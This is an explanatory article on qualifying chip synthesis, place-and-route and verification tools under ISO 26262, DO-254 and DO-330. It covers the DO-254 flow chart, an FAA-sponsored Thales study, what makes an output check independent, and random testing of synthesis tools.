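Version 7.2 might fix both bugs, but it might also introduce new ones, so the supplier would have to qualify it again. Wildmoser counts building a test suite as a one-time cost, and maintaining and using it as recurring costs. Some vendors reduce the recurring work by changing the tool less often. Quadros (2023) explains in *Software on wheels* that the chip designer Arm freezes a copy of its compiler every few years, qualifies it and maintains it for a long period. Customers therefore wait longer for improvements.

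### Vendor qualification kits

A vendor can supply much of this work as a qualification kit. Bagnara estimates that a compiler needs tens of thousands of tests and a good kit cuts the user's effort by a factor of ten to a hundred. In a kit, he looks for a safety manual, document templates, a validated test suite, and automation scripts that the user can inspect. Users should be able to add tests and repeat any test without the kit. The steering supplier would need this flexibility for its tests on mixed signed and unsigned numbers.

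Some kits instead support a TCL1 rating based on checks in the design flow. *What Is Automotive Tool Confidence Level 1?* (McLellan, 2016) describes such kits from the chip-tool vendor Cadence, which contain a safety manual, an analysis of the tools' confidence levels and a report by TÜV SÜD. The steering supplier runs too few checks to claim TCL1, and none of these items is a test suite it could use to qualify the tool at TCL3.

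The safety manual sets the conditions under which the vendor's evidence holds. It may list the permitted settings, known malfunctions and checks the user must perform. TÜV SÜD expects users of a certified tool to follow the manual and to document that they do so, for example in a usage guideline. If they use the tool in a way the manual does not cover, they must rate that use themselves. Arm's kit also includes a report on all known safety-related defects in the compiler.

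A large test suite may still omit tests that a particular project needs. A kit with 20,000 tests, for example, is little help in detecting wrong power-up values if none of the tests checks them. Wildmoser therefore wants users to be able to trace each potential failure to the tests that would reveal it.

### What is a certificate worth?

TÜV SÜD bases its tool certificates on the vendor's development process, validation of the main use cases and, where applicable, use history. MathWorks submitted its tool classifications, records showing that its developers had followed their documented process, and the validation evidence. Semiconductor Engineering warned that some certificates are based on less evidence.

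One argument for certificates is that a vendor can do the qualification work once and spare each customer from repeating it, as McLellan says. Quadros argues similarly that qualifying a compiler can take several person-years and does nothing to distinguish the customer's product from its competitors. Both write on behalf of companies that sell tools, but the saving in effort is plausible when many customers use the same version in similar ways.

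A better argument for outside assessment is that an auditor invited by the vendor can inspect source code, internal bug reports and review records that a chip supplier usually cannot see. Without that assessment, most customers would have no practical way to evaluate the vendor's development process.

Bagnara, the harshest critic, argues that nobody can certify a tool in general, because qualification depends on how the tool is actually used. He calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, for which he holds some certification agencies partly responsible, and he expects expert witnesses to refute such claims in court within 30 seconds. Certifiers do sometimes use the language that critics dislike. According to eeNews Europe, the body that assessed Synopsys's tools certified that they had "achieved" TCL1, which is wording that Siemens objects to.

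Siemens also warns about reports that claim to cover all future versions, and about disclaimers that leave the customer to confirm the evidence. It advises customers to check that the vendor will keep the evidence for 20 years after release. The certifier's independence is also limited, since the vendor may choose the certifier, as MathWorks chose TÜV SÜD.

Bagnara is right that a certificate cannot replace the user's own assessment. But the report behind the certificate can contain useful evidence, and he tells customers to read it in full.

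The steering supplier could reasonably rely on such a report for the evaluation of the vendor's process. It would first have to confirm that the report covers version 7.1, its Linux release, the speed setting and the constructs in its HDL. It should still run the vendor's tests, and the tests it has added, on its own machines. If the report covers only version 7.0, the supplier needs evidence about everything that changed, or must validate 7.1 itself.

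The project's safety assessor then judges whether the evidence as a whole is convincing. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, notes that no qualification scheme exists for these assessors and that the industry relies on their experience and reputation.

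## How does DO-254 decide whether a tool must be qualified?

Engineers on an aircraft project take each tool through a flow chart, Figure 11-1 in section 11.4 of DO-254, rather than rating the tool's impact and error detection. The chart has ten numbered items, which Cadence reproduces in a paper for its customers. Three of them are questions that can end the process before qualification.

The chart dates from 2000. EASA in 2020 and the FAA in 2022 published objectives that change how engineers should read several of its items, and the two agencies use the same wording on tools. Each objective has a number beginning with "CD", a prefix the FAA uses for custom devices, such as FPGAs. The FAA's section on tools also covers simple custom devices. *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254 Programs?* (Lange, Reeve and Wiltgen, 2023) mistakenly takes "CD" to mean "complex designs" and concludes that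 the objectives do not apply to simple chips. The paper is otherwise a useful guide to the chart, though it comes from Siemens and a consultancy that partners with Siemens.

### Identifying the tool and its job

At item 1, the team records the tool, its revision and the environment it needs. At item 2, the team records which design or verification process the tool supports and what the tool does in that process. The team needs to assess only the functions it uses. For example, if the design is entirely digital, the team can leave out a simulator's analogue features. It can also assess a tool's design functions separately from its verification functions, or assess several tools together as one chain.

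The team also considers the tool's limitations at this point, and the vendor's list of known problems is the obvious source. The FAA does not ask for evidence of a formal review of that list if somebody has completely and independently assessed the tool's output. This is reasonable because a complete check would catch the effects of both known and unknown bugs. But ignoring the list would be unwise, because it helps testers choose test cases. For example, if the vendor has reported that the synthesis tool drops the top bit of some subtractions, a tester who knows this will include the sensor gaps that expose the fault.

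### Does anyone check the output?

At item 3, the team asks whether the tool's output is independently assessed. If it is, the team documents the assessment and the work on that tool ends. This applies to every kind of tool at every design assurance level.

DO-254 gives little guidance on what counts as an independent assessment. Lange and colleagues report that "clever project teams" have for years cited independent assessment or a tool's history as reasons to skip qualification, often without sufficient evidence. They give no figures, but Reeve's consultancy reviews such projects with FAA authority, so she is in a good position to know.

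The agencies responded with objective CD-10, which requires the team to justify the assessment's coverage. How complete the assessment has to be depends on what the team uses the tool for. A team that uses a simulator to verify one requirement has to check the simulator's results for that requirement, while a team that uses it to verify all of them has to check much more.

The FAA says the assessment is meant to completely cover the errors a tool could introduce or fail to detect, but the objective requires only "sufficient" coverage. It gives no percentage, so the team and the authority have to agree on what is enough.

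For complex chips, objective CD-5 adds a task that DO-254 does not mention explicitly. The team should review the synthesis and place-and-route reports to make sure the tools ran properly. This objective is part of the design review, not the flow chart, so it still applies after a tool has left the chart at item 3. A careful review might well catch a synthesis run that stopped early, or a message that the tool had removed a bit it treated as unused, but it would not catch a fault that the tool did not detect.

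### The type of tool and the level of the hardware

If nobody independently assesses the tool's output, the team checks at item 4 whether the tool is a design tool at DAL A, B or C, or a verification tool at DAL A or B. If it is neither, the assessment ends. The table shows what the chart requires for a tool that meets none of the conditions for ending the assessment early.

| | DAL A or B | DAL C | Below DAL C |
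|---|---|---|---|
| **Design tool** | Design tool qualification | Basic qualification | Nothing further |
| **Verification tool** | Basic qualification | Nothing further | Nothing further |

Item 4 also exempts tools "used to assess the completion of verification testing". This exemption mainly applies to code coverage tools, which record which parts of the HDL code a set of simulations has exercised. The FAA calls the wording misleading because code coverage does not measure whether the tests cover the requirements.

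Suppose an engineer forgets to write the counter in the comparison logic, so the motor stops after one disagreement instead of three. The tests can still exercise every line of the existing HDL. The coverage tool would then correctly report 100%, even though the logic for one requirement is missing and no test checks for it.

The agencies therefore keep the exemption only for tools that measure how much of the HDL the requirements-based tests have exercised. If a tool generates the tests itself and uses coverage to determine when the requirements are verified, the team has to treat it as a verification tool and, at DAL A or B, continue the assessment through the chart.

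### What a tool's history can do

At item 5, the team asks whether the tool has relevant history. DO-254 describes this as showing that the tool has been "previously used and has been found to produce acceptable results". On the original chart, no further work is needed if the answer is yes.

The FAA warns that readers can misinterpret this item as accepting any previous use. Under objective CD-11, the team should provide enough data to show that the history is relevant and credible, and that it justifies expecting correct results in the proposed use. The objective does not specify which data to provide, but the conditions TÜV SÜD applies to automotive tools, such as a comparable environment and a systematic record of errors, would be a reasonable place to start.

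The agencies are stricter about design tools. A team should not use history alone to assess or qualify them, only to fill particular gaps in other evidence. Lange and colleagues describe this as a general warning that history alone may be insufficient, and they suggest that it may have added to the confusion. The FAA's wording is narrower than their summary because it restricts only design tools, so a verification tool can still leave the chart at item 5 if its history is good enough.

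It is less clear whether the rule applies to design tools at DAL C. The agencies attach it to item 9, which concerns design tools at DAL A and B, but they word it for "design tools" without mentioning a level. Read literally, it rules out relying on tool history at DAL C too. A supplier using a design tool at DAL C should settle the question with the authority before relying on the tool's history.

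### Basic qualification and design tool qualification

If none of these exemptions applies, the tool needs qualification. At item 6, the team establishes a baseline, which is the exact tool version and configuration that the evidence will describe, and sets up a way to report problems with the tool.

For basic qualification (item 7), the team makes and follows a plan to confirm, by analysis or testing, that the tool produces correct outputs for its intended use. According to Lange and colleagues, teams usually write down the tool's functions as requirements and test each one.

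One example is a lint program that enforces coding rules. The team treats each rule as a requirement and runs the program on HDL that obeys the rule and HDL that breaks it. If a rule bans subtractions that mix signed and unsigned numbers, the program should reject a file that contains one and accept a file that does not.

Later steps in the design flow seldom reveal a lint program's mistakes, because HDL can break a coding rule and still pass every simulation. At DAL A, a team that relies on lint to show compliance with its coding standard therefore has to qualify the program. Its synthesis tool may be exempt from qualification at item 3 of the chart, because that item comes before any question about the type of tool. The Thales study for the FAA, by contrast, ranked lint programs as not critical and synthesis tools as among the most critical. The team can avoid qualifying the lint program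 if engineers check the HDL against the rules themselves and use the program only to find problems sooner.

Design tool qualification, at item 9, is much more demanding, and DO-254 contains few instructions for it. The team may use the strategies in the standard's Appendix B, the tool rules in the aviation software standard DO-178B, or another method that the authority accepts. Lange and colleagues say this leaves applicants to work out qualification on their own, under authorities who are "notoriously stringent" about it.

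The FAA-sponsored *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) describes the DO-178B rules. The applicant writes operational requirements that cover the tool's functions, environment and expected responses, including responses under abnormal conditions. The applicant must then demonstrate that the tool meets these requirements and supply records of how the developer built, verified and controlled it. The tool must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same environment always gives the same output. A place-and-route tool that makes partly random changes meets this condition only if the team fixes the random seed.

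The greatest obstacle Kornecki describes is lack of access to the part of a tool that does the translation. This part is usually the vendor's intellectual property, and the customer cannot get its requirements, design or code. He considers the effort "most likely doomed" unless the applicant wrote the tool or the vendor discloses those details.

### DO-330 and the five qualification levels

RTCA published DO-330 in December 2011 to replace the tool rules in DO-178B, and the two agencies now permit hardware teams to use it at item 9. Software projects are switching gradually. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows a company with an established process that the FAA has already accepted to keep using the older rules, including those on tools, if it meets certain conditions.

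DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most rigorous, to TQL-5. It sets out what a team must do at each level but leaves each industry to decide which tools belong there, as Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains. For airborne software, the decision is in DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, which sorts tools by three criteria:

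- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the team uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

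The qualification level then depends on the criterion and on the software level, which runs from A to D in the same order as the DALs. LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, lists the qualification levels below. Rapita Systems, another vendor, gives the same levels for criteria 1 and 2.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
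| **Criterion 2** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Criterion 3** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The agencies do not provide a separate table for hardware tools. A hardware team that chooses DO-330 would naturally use its DAL in place of the software level, but it should agree on this with the authority.

Criterion 2 is new, since DO-178B had only two categories, development tools and verification tools. Pothon explains it by the principle that software should pass through several filters, each of which may catch what another has missed. Suppose we apply the criteria to a hardware tool such as an equivalence checker. If the team uses it only to show that the netlist matches the HDL, the checker meets criterion 3. If the team also uses that result to justify not simulating the netlist, the checker has removed a filter and meets criterion 2. At DAL A it would then need TQL-4 instead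 of TQL-5.

At TQL-5, the evidence mainly covers the functions the user needs. The user writes these down as operational requirements and tests the tool against them in the environment where it will run. TQL-4 also requires a description of every function in the tool, more detail on its architecture, and verification that it meets its own requirements. Without that evidence, the team can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the additional credit. The team with the equivalence checker would then go back to simulating its netlist.

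At the highest levels, qualifying a tool resembles developing flight software. The tool's developer verifies its specification, design and code, and measures how thoroughly the tests exercise them. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise the external routines the tool depends on, such as those for handling files and allocating memory.

FAS, a forum of aviation software specialists, advises that anyone who qualifies a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must also qualify the tools used to build or verify it, unless someone verifies those tools' output. Under this advice, a vendor seeking TQL-1 for a synthesis tool would have to consider whether the compiler that built it needs qualification. FAS papers are informational and do not count as official guidance.

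A small program that checks a large tool's output may be easier to qualify than the tool itself. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated this for NASA with a model checker that records the justification for its results in a proof certificate. A separate program checks the certificate, and the team would qualify that program under DO-330 instead of the model checker.

### A synthesis tool and a simulator at DAL A

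Suppose the comparison logic now guards a motor that moves part of an aircraft's tail, and its failure could be catastrophic, so the hardware is at DAL A.

The team records version 7.1 of the synthesis tool, its Linux release and its purpose. For item 3, the team cites tests on the netlist and the finished chip. Lange and colleagues write that DO-254 already requires such testing and that the industry accepts it as a reason not to qualify synthesis and place-and-route tools. But the team still has to justify the coverage under CD-10. Adding an equivalence check makes the case much stronger, as in the automotive example. The assessment then ends without qualification of the synthesis tool, and the team reviews the tool's reports under CD-5.

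The team then applies the chart to the equivalence checker as a verification tool. If nothing independently assesses the checker's results, the team can cite the tool's relevant history or carry out a basic qualification.

Without adequate checks on the netlist, the assessment continues to item 4, where the synthesis tool counts as a design tool at DAL A. The tool's history can support the case at item 5 but cannot end the assessment. The team must still set up a baseline and problem reporting, then complete design tool qualification. Under DO-330, the tool meets criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. A supplier that bought the tool could hardly qualify it without the vendor's records, which is one reason aviation projects usually check the output instead.

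The simulator's assessment depends on how the team uses it. If engineers use it only to look for early mistakes and later verify everything by other means, item 3 is easy to satisfy. More often, they want credit for the simulation results. In that case, Lange and colleagues suggest running the same tests on different versions of the design and comparing the results, with physical tests on the chip as the main check. If the simulator wrongly reported that the motor stops after three disagreements, the real chip would give a different result on the same test.

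However, hardware tests cannot confirm every simulation. The FAA recommends physical testing but accepts that a team may need to simulate the final netlist for some requirements, such as those on timing, abnormal conditions and features that engineers cannot reach from the chip's pins. For example, a requirement might cover how the logic responds if electrical interference puts the counter into a state it should never enter. If engineers cannot force the real chip into that state, they have no physical result to compare with the simulation.

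For these requirements, the team needs another independent check or has to continue through the chart. Item 4 does not exempt the simulator, because it is a verification tool used at DAL A. At item 5, a relevant and credible history of the tool's use could be enough. Otherwise, the team carries out a basic qualification of the simulator functions it uses, perhaps at TQL-5.

At DAL C, an unchecked simulator would need nothing further, and an unchecked synthesis tool would need only a basic qualification.

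### Comparison with ISO 26262

ISO 26262 rates error detection on a graded scale, whereas DO-254 uses a yes-or-no judgment. The two approaches are still similar, because a tool that could do harm avoids qualification under ISO 26262 only if its error-detection rating is high. Under both standards, the important decision is whether the checks are good enough to make qualification unnecessary.

ISO 26262 makes it easier than DO-254 does to present an optimistic opinion as a rating, because it sets no threshold for high confidence. A team can also count preventive measures toward the rating, such as a ban on an HDL construct. The ban may work well, but the team can claim credit for it without anyone inspecting the netlist. It would not satisfy item 3 of the DO-254 chart, which concerns the tool's output.

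Under DO-254, a team may wrongly take full credit for a partial check. For example, netlist simulation of a large design independently assesses only part of the synthesis tool's output. A team that must answer yes or no to whether the output is independently assessed has a strong reason to say yes, since a no at DAL A can lead to TQL-1. The practice that Lange and colleagues describe fits this pattern. With CD-10, the agencies have added a question about coverage, which teams must now answer by judgement, much like the automotive rating.

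A synthesis tool whose output is not checked needs qualification under ISO 26262 even at ASIL A, but not under DO-254 at DAL D. DO-254 demands more of tools that can insert an error than of tools that can only miss one, whereas ISO 26262 gives both the same impact rating. Under ISO 26262, a history of use alone could in principle qualify a synthesis tool for ASIL D, but the FAA and EASA have ruled this out for design tools.

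The ISO 26262 rating is probably easier to abuse than its DO-254 counterpart, more because of who reviews the argument than how the standards are worded. An aviation team submits its plan to an authority that can refuse to certify the product. An automotive team has to convince an assessor, who may work for the same company.

### The revision of DO-254

DO-254 is being revised. The joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE first met on 22 April 2024, according to *Order 8110.105B and the Evolution of Guidance Surrounding DO-254*, a blog post by one of its members. That June, RTCA directed the committee to report on what should change and how (RTCA, 2024). Work on the text began in February 2025, with a target of two to three years (StClair, 2025, *RTCA Blog*).

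The FAA (2026) listed DO-254A as in progress in June 2026, along with a volume of supporting information and a new circular, AC 20-152B. EUROCAE's *Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* gives 31 March 2028 as the target date for the European version, slightly beyond the three years StClair mentioned.

StClair lists the committee's guiding principles, which are to keep the standard's philosophy, avoid significant changes to its structure, and merge in the objectives of the current circulars. The requirements for sufficient coverage and credible history would then become part of DO-254. He does not list any change to the flow chart.

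## Why do aviation projects check outputs instead of qualifying tools, and when is a check independent?

Aviation teams rarely reach the design tool qualification at the end of the DO-254 flow chart because they claim an independent assessment of the tool's output at item 3. In their study for the FAA, Fischler and colleagues conclude that current practice "commonly skirts" the qualification of synthesis and place-and-route tools. Teams review some of the output by hand, test the configured chip, and present both together as the assessment. The FAA's designated representatives generally accept this, perhaps partly because they know that qualification is currently impractical.

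### What the study examined

The FAA wanted to know whether ordinary verification catches every class of error that an unqualified design tool might introduce. Fischler and colleagues based their answer on engineers' experience. They reconstructed how Thales teams had designed two FPGAs for head-worn displays, including which tool they used at each step. They also spoke to engineers in other Thales divisions, staff at the main chip and tool vendors, and eight designers at scientific institutions, where a faulty chip could ruin an expensive experiment or cause a radiation accident.

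This evidence is detailed, but most of it comes from one company describing its own projects, and neither chip had yet completed the work that DO-254 requires. The study can show how engineers work and which flaws they noticed, but it did not test how many tool errors their checks would catch.

### The display controller

One of the two chips controls the display in a new version of Scorpion, a helmet system for pilots of the A-10, F-16 and other aircraft. The chip prepares video for a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels at 480 frames a second.

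The engineers drew the design as connected blocks, wrote HDL for the lowest-level blocks and reviewed it by eye. Compiling it to a netlist produced the 10,000 warnings mentioned earlier. The engineers fixed every error, because the tool would not continue otherwise, but left most of the warnings unresolved. According to Fischler and colleagues, clearing all the warnings would have uncovered many of the flaws that simulation later exposed.

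Simulating the HDL led to two rounds of corrections, and simulating the netlist revealed more flaws. Simulation with timing was so slow that the engineers could run only a small fraction of the test bench. They also tested the real chip on its intended circuit board, which gave realistic timing and power, but they could not run the same set of tests as in simulation. The board tests still found flaws, most of which came from wrong entries in the timing file or differences between the board and its specification. At least one flaw required the engineers to return to the HDL.

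Nobody had yet reviewed whether the test bench covered every requirement. The project had only partly completed both parts of the usual independent assessment, a manual review and tests on the device. At that stage it could not have justified its coverage as objective CD-10 now requires.

### Were the tools to blame?

Fischler and colleagues traced none of the flaws in either chip to a properly used design tool. When a check missed a flaw, a developer's mistake was at least part of the cause. On the second chip, for example, the engineers forgot to put timing constraints on some reset lines and secondary clocks.

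This finding covers only the flaws that somebody noticed. Five to ten years earlier, the same teams had found one or two synthesis errors in half of their projects, which they could correct by reorganising the HDL. Elsewhere in the study, several developers say they cannot point to a single synthesis error in the past decade. The study also rates the risk of an incorrect translation "very low", a grade it reserves for faults that no contributing designer had met or heard of. Both statements are hard to reconcile with those earlier errors. The earlier errors are the better guide for a safety project, since they show that a professional team can get a wrong netlist from correct HDL.

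Place-and-route errors are harder to attribute. If a layout misses a timing requirement, the tool may be faulty or the engineer may have left out a constraint. No designer could report a proven fault in a place-and-route tool, but all wanted early tests or simulation before trusting a layout. Suspicious incidents were more common with new versions of a chip, especially new generations.

The designers had firmer evidence against the ready-made circuit blocks that vendors supply for common functions such as controlling memory. One vendor took six months to correct a faulty memory-access controller, and the designer eventually wrote his own.

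### Why the teams did not qualify their tools

A vendor may have no records suitable for qualifying a synthesis tool, and if it does, it will probably want a substantial payment or a confidentiality agreement to share them. Aerospace companies buy too few chips to have much influence over vendors. Designers told Fischler and colleagues that vendors release an early bug fix only for customers who may place extremely large orders.

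A tool's history is also hard to use. Most of it comes from outside aviation, and companies seldom publish details of their projects. The vendors' public defect lists contained no unfixed bugs, which suggests that vendors disclose a problem only once they have a solution. One vendor kept its full list in an internal system that customers could not see.

The tools also change quickly. Chip makers introduce a new generation every three or four years, and one vendor released new software about every six months. A team that has qualified one version must either go without later bug fixes or repeat the qualification. A OneSpin manager quoted in Semiconductor Engineering describes using old, "proven" versions with their optimisations switched off as a way to reduce risk. He adds that this makes more work for the designers, who cannot take full advantage of the available technology.

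Output checks avoid most of these problems, and a team has to test the finished chip anyway. A note in DO-254 discourages teams from using a design tool that has neither an independent assessment nor a relevant history, because qualifying it may be too difficult. Airborne software teams similarly tend to leave compilers unqualified and test the compiled program against its requirements. At the highest level, they also examine the compiler's output.

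These are good reasons to prefer output checks, but a particular check may still be inadequate. If a representative accepts thin testing because the alternative is impractical, that acceptance doesn't make the chip any safer.

### What did the study recommend?

Fischler and colleagues make 25 recommendations, several of which respond to flaws they saw. For instance, they recommend that teams treat the timing file as source code, because so many errors came from it. The table compares some of the main recommendations with the FAA's 2022 circular.

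| Recommendation | 2022 circular |
|---|---|
| **Clarify whether DO-330 applies to FPGA tools** | Met. Teams may use it to qualify design tools. |
| **Assess ready-made circuit blocks independently** | Met. Seven objectives cover choosing, verifying and integrating them. |
| **Treat timing constraints as source code** | Largely met. The constraints are part of the detailed design, which teams review at DAL A and B. |
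| **Check the layout's timing more thoroughly** | Largely met. Teams verify timing across temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. |
| **Show that the same inputs reproduce the same configuration** | Partly met. Teams record what they need to replicate the chip, but need not build it twice. |
| **Accept timing simulations only with confirming hardware measurements** | Partly met. Teams must justify relying on anything other than a physical test. |
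| **Review resets and clock domains** | No specific objective for custom chips. |
| **Keep a register of well-tried chip and tool versions** | Not met. |
| **Allow qualification of a tool's stable core** | Not met. |

The last two recommendations were meant to make frequently changing tools easier to qualify. They would have let a team rely on the evidence for the unchanged core and check only the part specific to the new chip. Without them, a new place-and-route release is still about as hard to qualify as it was in 2020.

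The study may not have prompted the changes that did happen, because the proposal for the matching European text predates the study's publication. EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020) responds to comments on that proposal.

### What makes a check independent?

A check is independent of a tool to the extent that the cause of a tool's error would not also make the check miss it. Running the same version of the synthesis tool twice would not catch a repeatable bug, because both netlists would contain the same error. Simulating the netlist is better because the simulator does a different job and would have to fail in a different way to miss the error.

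Using another vendor's tool can remove another shared cause of error. Fischler and colleagues warn that the best verification tools may come from the company that supplied the design tools, so a single misconception could both create an error and cause the check to miss it. They say that simulating a layout as the "next step" in an integrated placement and simulation tool would significantly weaken a claim of independence, but they would accept two distinct simulators from the same vendor if the simulators are uncorrelated.

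Buying from a different vendor does not guarantee independence either, because chip makers give their timing rules to other tool companies. In the steering example, a timing analyser used the wrong delay for one type of wire. If that delay came from the chip maker's data, another company's analyser would use the same wrong delay and also report that the signal arrives in time.

People can introduce shared errors too, so the study says that someone outside the design team should preferably write the test bench. The same reasoning applies to the timing file, which an engineer writes and both the place-and-route tool and the timing analyser use. If the engineer forgets to constrain a reset line, the place-and-route tool may route it badly and the timing analyser may not check it. A colleague who reviews the file against the requirements might notice the omission.

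A fully independent check may still cover too few cases, as a test of only three sensor gaps would in the steering example. Coverage also gets harder as chips grow. Fischler and colleagues point out that if the design is faulty, even an input the chip should ignore in some situations could affect the output. A complete test would have to vary those inputs too, which multiplies the number of cases.

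### Four ways to check a netlist

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss | What it may share with the synthesis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence checking** | Whether the netlist and the HDL compute the same function | Timing errors, and mistakes already in the HDL | Program code that interprets the HDL |
| **Gate-level simulation** | How the netlist responds to the test bench | Errors that no test triggers | The vendor's description of how each gate behaves |
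| **Second synthesis tool** | Whether two tools produce equivalent netlists from the same HDL | Errors that both tools make | A misreading of the HDL's rules |
| **Tests on the device** | How the finished chip responds | Errors that no test triggers, and timing faults that appear only on other chips or in other conditions | Very little |

Equivalence checking is the best of the four at catching an error like the missing bit. But it cannot show that the engineer wrote the right HDL, so the project still needs tests against the requirements.

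Tests on the device examine the product itself, including the chip's layout and programming, without relying on a software model of its gates. Semiconductor Engineering reports that interface tests work best on the hardware that will fly, because the electrical signals matter there. The main weakness of testing on the device is coverage. Feeding a full set of tests into the hardware may be difficult, as the display controller showed, and a team usually tests only one or two chips. If a signal arrives slightly later than the specification allows, those chips may still work while others from the same production line fail.

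Fischler and colleagues were most interested in the second synthesis tool. Two tools given the same HDL should produce netlists with the same logic, though with different names and in a different order. They suggest putting both netlists into a standard order with standard names and checking that they are identical. But they note that synthesis tools insert storage elements and rearrange logic to help place-and-route, so two correct netlists may still differ after reordering and renaming.

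A useful comparison therefore has to examine what the netlists do. The study found no automated tool for this and calls that a significant gap. But a team with an equivalence checker can compare the first netlist directly with the HDL and doesn't need the second. Lange and colleagues show OneSpin's checker doing this for FPGAs and call it an excellent independent assessment of synthesis. OneSpin describes the product as a sequential equivalence checker, which compares behaviour over successive clock ticks. This helps when synthesis has moved or added storage elements, since the two versions no longer match element by element. MathWorks names Siemens' FormalPro as another product for checking logical equivalence.

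The study's statement is misleading as a guide to current practice, because a team can now buy a tool that does what Fischler and colleagues wanted from netlist comparison. The evidence for this comes from OneSpin and MathWorks, which both sell tools for this work. Neither company's description shows what was on sale in February 2020, and the statement may have been accurate if it referred only to comparing two independent netlists.

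### Why is place and route harder to check?

Fischler and colleagues argue that independent assessment is clearly defined only when there is a single correct output. Place and route has an enormous number of correct outputs. If two tools produce different layouts from the same netlist, both may be correct, so the difference does not show that either tool made an error.

This argument rules out comparing one layout with another, but a team can still compare a layout with what it is supposed to do. The layout must implement the same logic as the netlist, and every signal must arrive in time. An equivalence checker can test whether the logic matches, regardless of where the tool placed the gates, and Lange and colleagues show OneSpin's checker covering place and route as well as synthesis.

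Timing is harder to check independently. A timing analyser can cover the whole layout, but its results are only as reliable as the chip maker's delay data and the engineer's constraints. Checking the delay data independently requires measuring real chips, and those measurements cover only a few signals on a few devices, in conditions the laboratory can create. The display controller's engineers worried that the chip's own heat might push it outside its timing limits under heavy use, which a short test on a cool bench would not reveal.

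Simulation with timing is also awkward to use because optimising the layout removes some of the signals that engineers expect to see and the names of others. Engineers can rerun place and route without optimisation to find a problem, but they are then studying a different layout from the one they intend to use. When they switch optimisation back on, the problem may return.

Each configuration file has a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. A team can compare checksums to confirm that the layout it verified is the one it loads into the product.

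### How much does a shared fault matter?

Suppose that a fraction *e* of synthesis runs produce a wrong netlist. A fraction *c* of those errors have a cause that also affects the equivalence checker, so the checker misses all of them. It detects a fraction *d* of the rest. The share of runs that produce an undetected error is then:

*e* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)]

In an invented example where *e* is 1%, *d* is 99% and the tools share no faults, 1 run in 10,000 produces an undetected error. If 5% of the errors have a shared cause and the checker misses them, the rate rises to about 6 in 10,000, even though the checker still detects 99% of the other errors.

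In the steering project, this could happen if one vendor used the same code in the synthesis tool and the checker to calculate the width of a subtraction, and that code made the result one bit too narrow when the HDL mixed signed and unsigned numbers. The synthesis tool would build a netlist without the top bit. The checker would make the same error when interpreting the HDL, so it would compare the netlist with a version that also lacked the top bit and report a match.

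Improving the checker would not help much, and adding a different kind of check can help more, even if that check is mediocre. Raising *d* from 99% to 99.9% lowers the rate only from about 6 to 5.1 in 10,000, and even a checker that caught every unshared error would leave 5. Keeping the original checker and adding tests on the device that catch only half of the remaining errors, including half of those with a shared cause, would lower the rate from about 6 to about 3 in 10,000.

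The formula doesn't give the value of *c* for a particular project. A team can ask vendors whether their tools share code or data, but two tools with no code in common could still misread the HDL's rules in the same way. Teams should be wary of multiplying two tools' failure rates, because this assumes that *c* is zero.

### Who checks the checker?

If a team relies on an equivalence checker, someone has to establish that the checker works. The team could test it with another program, but that program could also be faulty and would need its own check. In principle this chain of checks has no end, but DO-254 ends it fairly quickly.

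At DAL C, a team can leave both its synthesis tool and its simulator unqualified. It can exempt the synthesis tool because the simulator checks the netlist, and the simulator is then exempt under the flow chart because it is a verification tool below DAL B. Fischler and colleagues suggest that a DAL C project should be able to qualify its verification tools and leave its synthesis tools unqualified, provided that something ensures complete test coverage. This would make particular sense for place and route, where the design tool changes too often to qualify and the team already relies on the checks for confidence.

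At DAL A or B, an unchecked verification tool needs a relevant history or a basic qualification. The chart has no step for checking the programs used in that qualification. Requiring less at each step is reasonable because a faulty checker does harm only if the design also contains an error that it misses. But this reasoning is much weaker if the two faults have a common cause, as the formula shows.

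Teams can also test their checks against each other. If functional simulation, timing simulation and physical tests all give the same results, Fischler and colleagues count this as independent evidence that each check has worked. In the earlier example, a program that feeds tests to the chip silently skips the sensor gap of 520. The simulator has a result for that case and the device test has none, so a team will find the omission if it compares the two sets of results case by case, but not if it only counts reported failures.

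According to the study, an unqualified program of this kind is unsuitable as the only means of achieving test coverage at DAL A or B. However, the study rates the risk of supplying the tests incorrectly as very low with a tool and medium to high by hand.

All of these comparisons rely on the expected results in the test bench, which someone wrote from their reading of the requirements. In its circular, the FAA therefore asks teams to review every test case to confirm that it suits the requirement it covers. That review depends on a person, who may misread the requirement in the same way. For example, the steering logic should switch off the motor when the readings differ by more than 40. If the designer, the test writer and the reviewer all take this to mean 40 or more, the simulator, the equivalence checker and tests of the finished chip will show no discrepancy, and the motor will wrongly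 switch off when the difference is exactly 40.

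## How often do these tools fail, and how much does a good record prove?

Several engineers in the Thales study could not recall any synthesis errors from the past decade. But researchers who look for tool errors have found them in almost every tool they tried. They use random testing, or fuzzing, in which a program generates thousands of inputs, runs the tool on each one and checks the results.

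### Random tests of synthesis tools

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, tested five tools with Verismith, a program that generates random designs in Verilog, a widely used HDL. A random design is useful only if it has a single correct behaviour, so Verismith keeps track of the signals it has already defined and avoids constructs with undefined results, such as selecting a bit that does not exist. It also connects every internal signal to the design's output to make an error in any of them visible.

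After synthesis, Verismith checks whether the netlist is equivalent to the original design. If they differ, it repeatedly removes parts of the design while preserving the error. In a sample of wrongly translated designs, the median length after this reduction was 11 lines.

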